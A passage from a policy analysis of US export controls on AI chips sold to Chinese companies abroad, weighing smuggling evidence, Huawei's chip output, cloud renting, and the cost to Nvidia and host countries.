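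The US government can refuse to supply more chips to either Johor or Shanghai, but it can do more in Johor. In Shanghai, it can't expect the police to seize Tencent's servers. On this point, the H200 rules are backwards, because they are stricter where American officials have more control.

A switch also can't recall a model that a developer has already trained and copied to Beijing, wherever the chips are located. It can only stop future use, so an American threat to cut off access is most effective against a company that needs the chips every day to serve customers.

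Chips in Johor might not stay there either. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

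Ordinary servers account for part of the gap. But the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. That range fits what Datasection paid for its B200s in Osaka, about $54,000 per chip, or roughly $435,000 for eight. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

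This is strong evidence of smuggling, but trade statistics can't show whether the servers came from Chinese-owned data centers, or from any data center. Smuggling into China is also an odd reason to treat H200s more strictly in Johor than in Shanghai. A licensed H200 in Shanghai is already in China, so a dishonest company there could pass it on without first getting it through customs.

The risk of smuggling is a much better reason to refuse a sale abroad when the chips are Blackwells, because BIS presumes denial for those in China too. If a Blackwell chip is smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen, the new owner gets a chip that BIS would almost certainly not have licensed for export there.

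### Would Chinese companies turn to Huawei?

Whether companies that can't buy American chips switch to Chinese ones depends partly on how many Chinese chips are available. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the American total of 6.89 million.

Huawei's chips are also slower. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In June 2026, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

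Chinese companies therefore couldn't replace their offshore chips with Huawei's for years. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes for the B200, Huawei's output in 2026 comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's median estimate of what Chinese companies use abroad is just over a million. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need between two and a half and six and a half years to make that much, with nothing left over for its present customers. (The wait would be shorter in practice, because the estimate leaves out other Chinese designers and Huawei is trying to expand.)

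In the short run, denying H200s to a data center in Johor can't increase Huawei's sales much, because Chinese factories already can't keep up with demand. The more serious worry is that in later years, unmet demand might raise prices and draw money into new factories, and engineers who have to use Huawei's software will get better at it.

Feith replies that Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American export controls to push them, and that Beijing wanted self-reliance in chips long before 2022. On this view, selling chips to China would subsidize its industry instead of slowing it. These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but a cutoff could still affect how fast it builds one.

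The United States may be able to slow Huawei more directly by restricting chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese chip and memory makers couldn't produce even their present "meager amounts" without foreign tools that the United States could control. If so, Washington doesn't have to sell chips in Johor to hold Huawei back. Feith disagrees with Patel and colleagues about renting, but they all favor the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

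American forecasts of Chinese weakness have been wrong before. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the officials who designed the first chip controls underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor, although the controls were supposed to stop Chinese factories well short of that. However, relying on weaker chips only works for companies that can get enough of them, and the 2026 estimates suggest that most can't.

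Those estimates also suggest that Huang is wrong to say China can make all the chips it needs. He made that claim in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he also argued that American sales will decide whether China's developers stay with CUDA. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang "tries to have many things both ways." The two claims can be reconciled, since a company with plenty of Huawei chips might still prefer Nvidia's. But while Chinese chips are this scarce, most H200s sold to a Chinese company add to its computing power rather than replace other chips.

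That counts against sales in China as much as sales abroad. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China have about the same total TPP as 250,000 B300s, which is more than Huawei's 2026 output even by the highest estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects to the H200 policy partly because, it says, the sales give China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have and help it develop better models.

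Renting American chips is much easier than switching to Huawei's. A Chinese company that can't buy H200s for Johor can rent chips up to the threshold from a local data center operator, or rent from an American cloud company in Virginia, where the threshold doesn't apply. As Nanos and colleagues note, Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. For Patel and colleagues, a move to American clouds should count as a success, because Washington can monitor those clouds best. Feith considers the same move a loophole and wants Congress to close it with the Remote Access Security Act. Nobody has published figures on how many Chinese customers have moved.

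### How much does scarcity hold Chinese developers back?

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint, according to Feith. The amount companies pay for chips in Osaka and Johor suggests that the shortage is real, as does Moonshot's warning that losing its offshore chips could double the time between its major models. Still, the companies have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it gives them an excuse for late products.

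However, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Patel and colleagues write that many American startups rely on Chinese models, which they would probably not do if the models were poor. A critic of export controls could reasonably doubt that years of chip scarcity have achieved much.

Feith's side answers that the scarcity was never complete. Chinese developers have smuggled chips, rented them and trained their models on the output of American models. Patel and colleagues draw a different lesson, but they agree in part, writing that Chinese labs use Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows it. The United States has never denied Chinese developers chips everywhere, so the present gap is poor evidence of what would happen if it did.

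A useful test would compare similar developers with and without offshore chips. Some Chinese subsidiaries reportedly bought large numbers of chips in the year before the May 2026 guidance, which might have made such a test possible. But nobody outside the industry knows which companies they were, so it is impossible to check whether their models improved faster than other developers'.

### Does it matter where a company trains its model?

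Locating a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia offers little protection against the Chinese state getting a powerful model. Once the model is finished, a developer can copy it from Johor to Beijing in hours. The government can also demand it before then, because China, like the United States, requires its companies to hand over data on request wherever they store it, as Richardson and colleagues note.

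Location matters more for running the model after training. In a war or a blockade, the Chinese government could take over every chip in Shanghai, while Malaysia or the United States might stop it from using the ones in Johor. An army would also be reckless to plan secret operations on machines in a foreign country, with the traffic passing through undersea cables. Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology. If military use is the main fear, an H200 in China is more dangerous than one abroad.

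*SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an article by Nanos and colleagues, reports that Chinese labs may start to train their models in China and run them overseas. The chips in China would then do the work that matters most to the state, while the chips abroad would mostly handle customer queries.

That would still help Chinese companies compete, which Feith thinks matters for security too. A company that can serve customers in Jakarta or São Paulo earns money for its next model and may win those countries over to Chinese technology. Huang would say that the company is at least using American chips. Who is right depends on whether customers become attached to the chips or to the models, and customers usually see only the models.

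Little public evidence shows what the Chinese state does with computing power abroad. The tenants in the best-documented deals are commercial companies, although the Defense Department lists Tencent as an alleged Chinese military company. None of the reports on those deals shows military work on the rented chips. Such work would be secret, so its absence from the reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

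### What does denial cost?

Losing its direct sales to China has cost Nvidia surprisingly little so far. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. Nvidia expects revenue of around $130 billion in the following quarter, with none from data center chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, but revenue per week would still rise by about 4 percent.

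Nvidia can do this because other customers want the chips. Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that Warren has used this point against Huang, asking why his company "wants to favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies" that need the chips. Huang's case is better for the long run, because if supply catches up with demand, Nvidia may want the Chinese market back and find that Huawei has it.

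Sales to Chinese companies abroad are harder to find in Nvidia's accounts. If a Malaysian operator buys servers to rent to ByteDance, the customer is the operator. Nvidia's revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, and an unknown part of that depends on Chinese tenants.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule. That equals about 12 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for a single quarter. The comparison is rough, since cloud contracts can run for years and cover much more than chips.

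Host countries are already losing business. Nanos and colleagues cite a report from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

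These losses come from the rule on renting and the new license requirement for Southeast Asia, not from the older policy against Chinese ownership. On its own, the ownership policy costs American sellers and host countries much less. If a Chinese company can't buy H200s for Johor, a Malaysian landlord can buy them and rent them out. Nvidia sells the same chips, Malaysia gets the same data center, and a local company earns the profit. But the more BIS restricts renting, the more of those sales the ownership policy will prevent.

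Beijing can also retaliate against stricter offshore rules. Patel and colleagues point out that American chip and server companies depend on Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China. According to Feith, the administration shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. It might shelve stricter offshore rules too if China objected to them as strongly.

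One of the most useful missing figures is the number of chips Chinese companies have applied to buy for data centers abroad, which BIS could supply. That number would still understate lost sales, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply.
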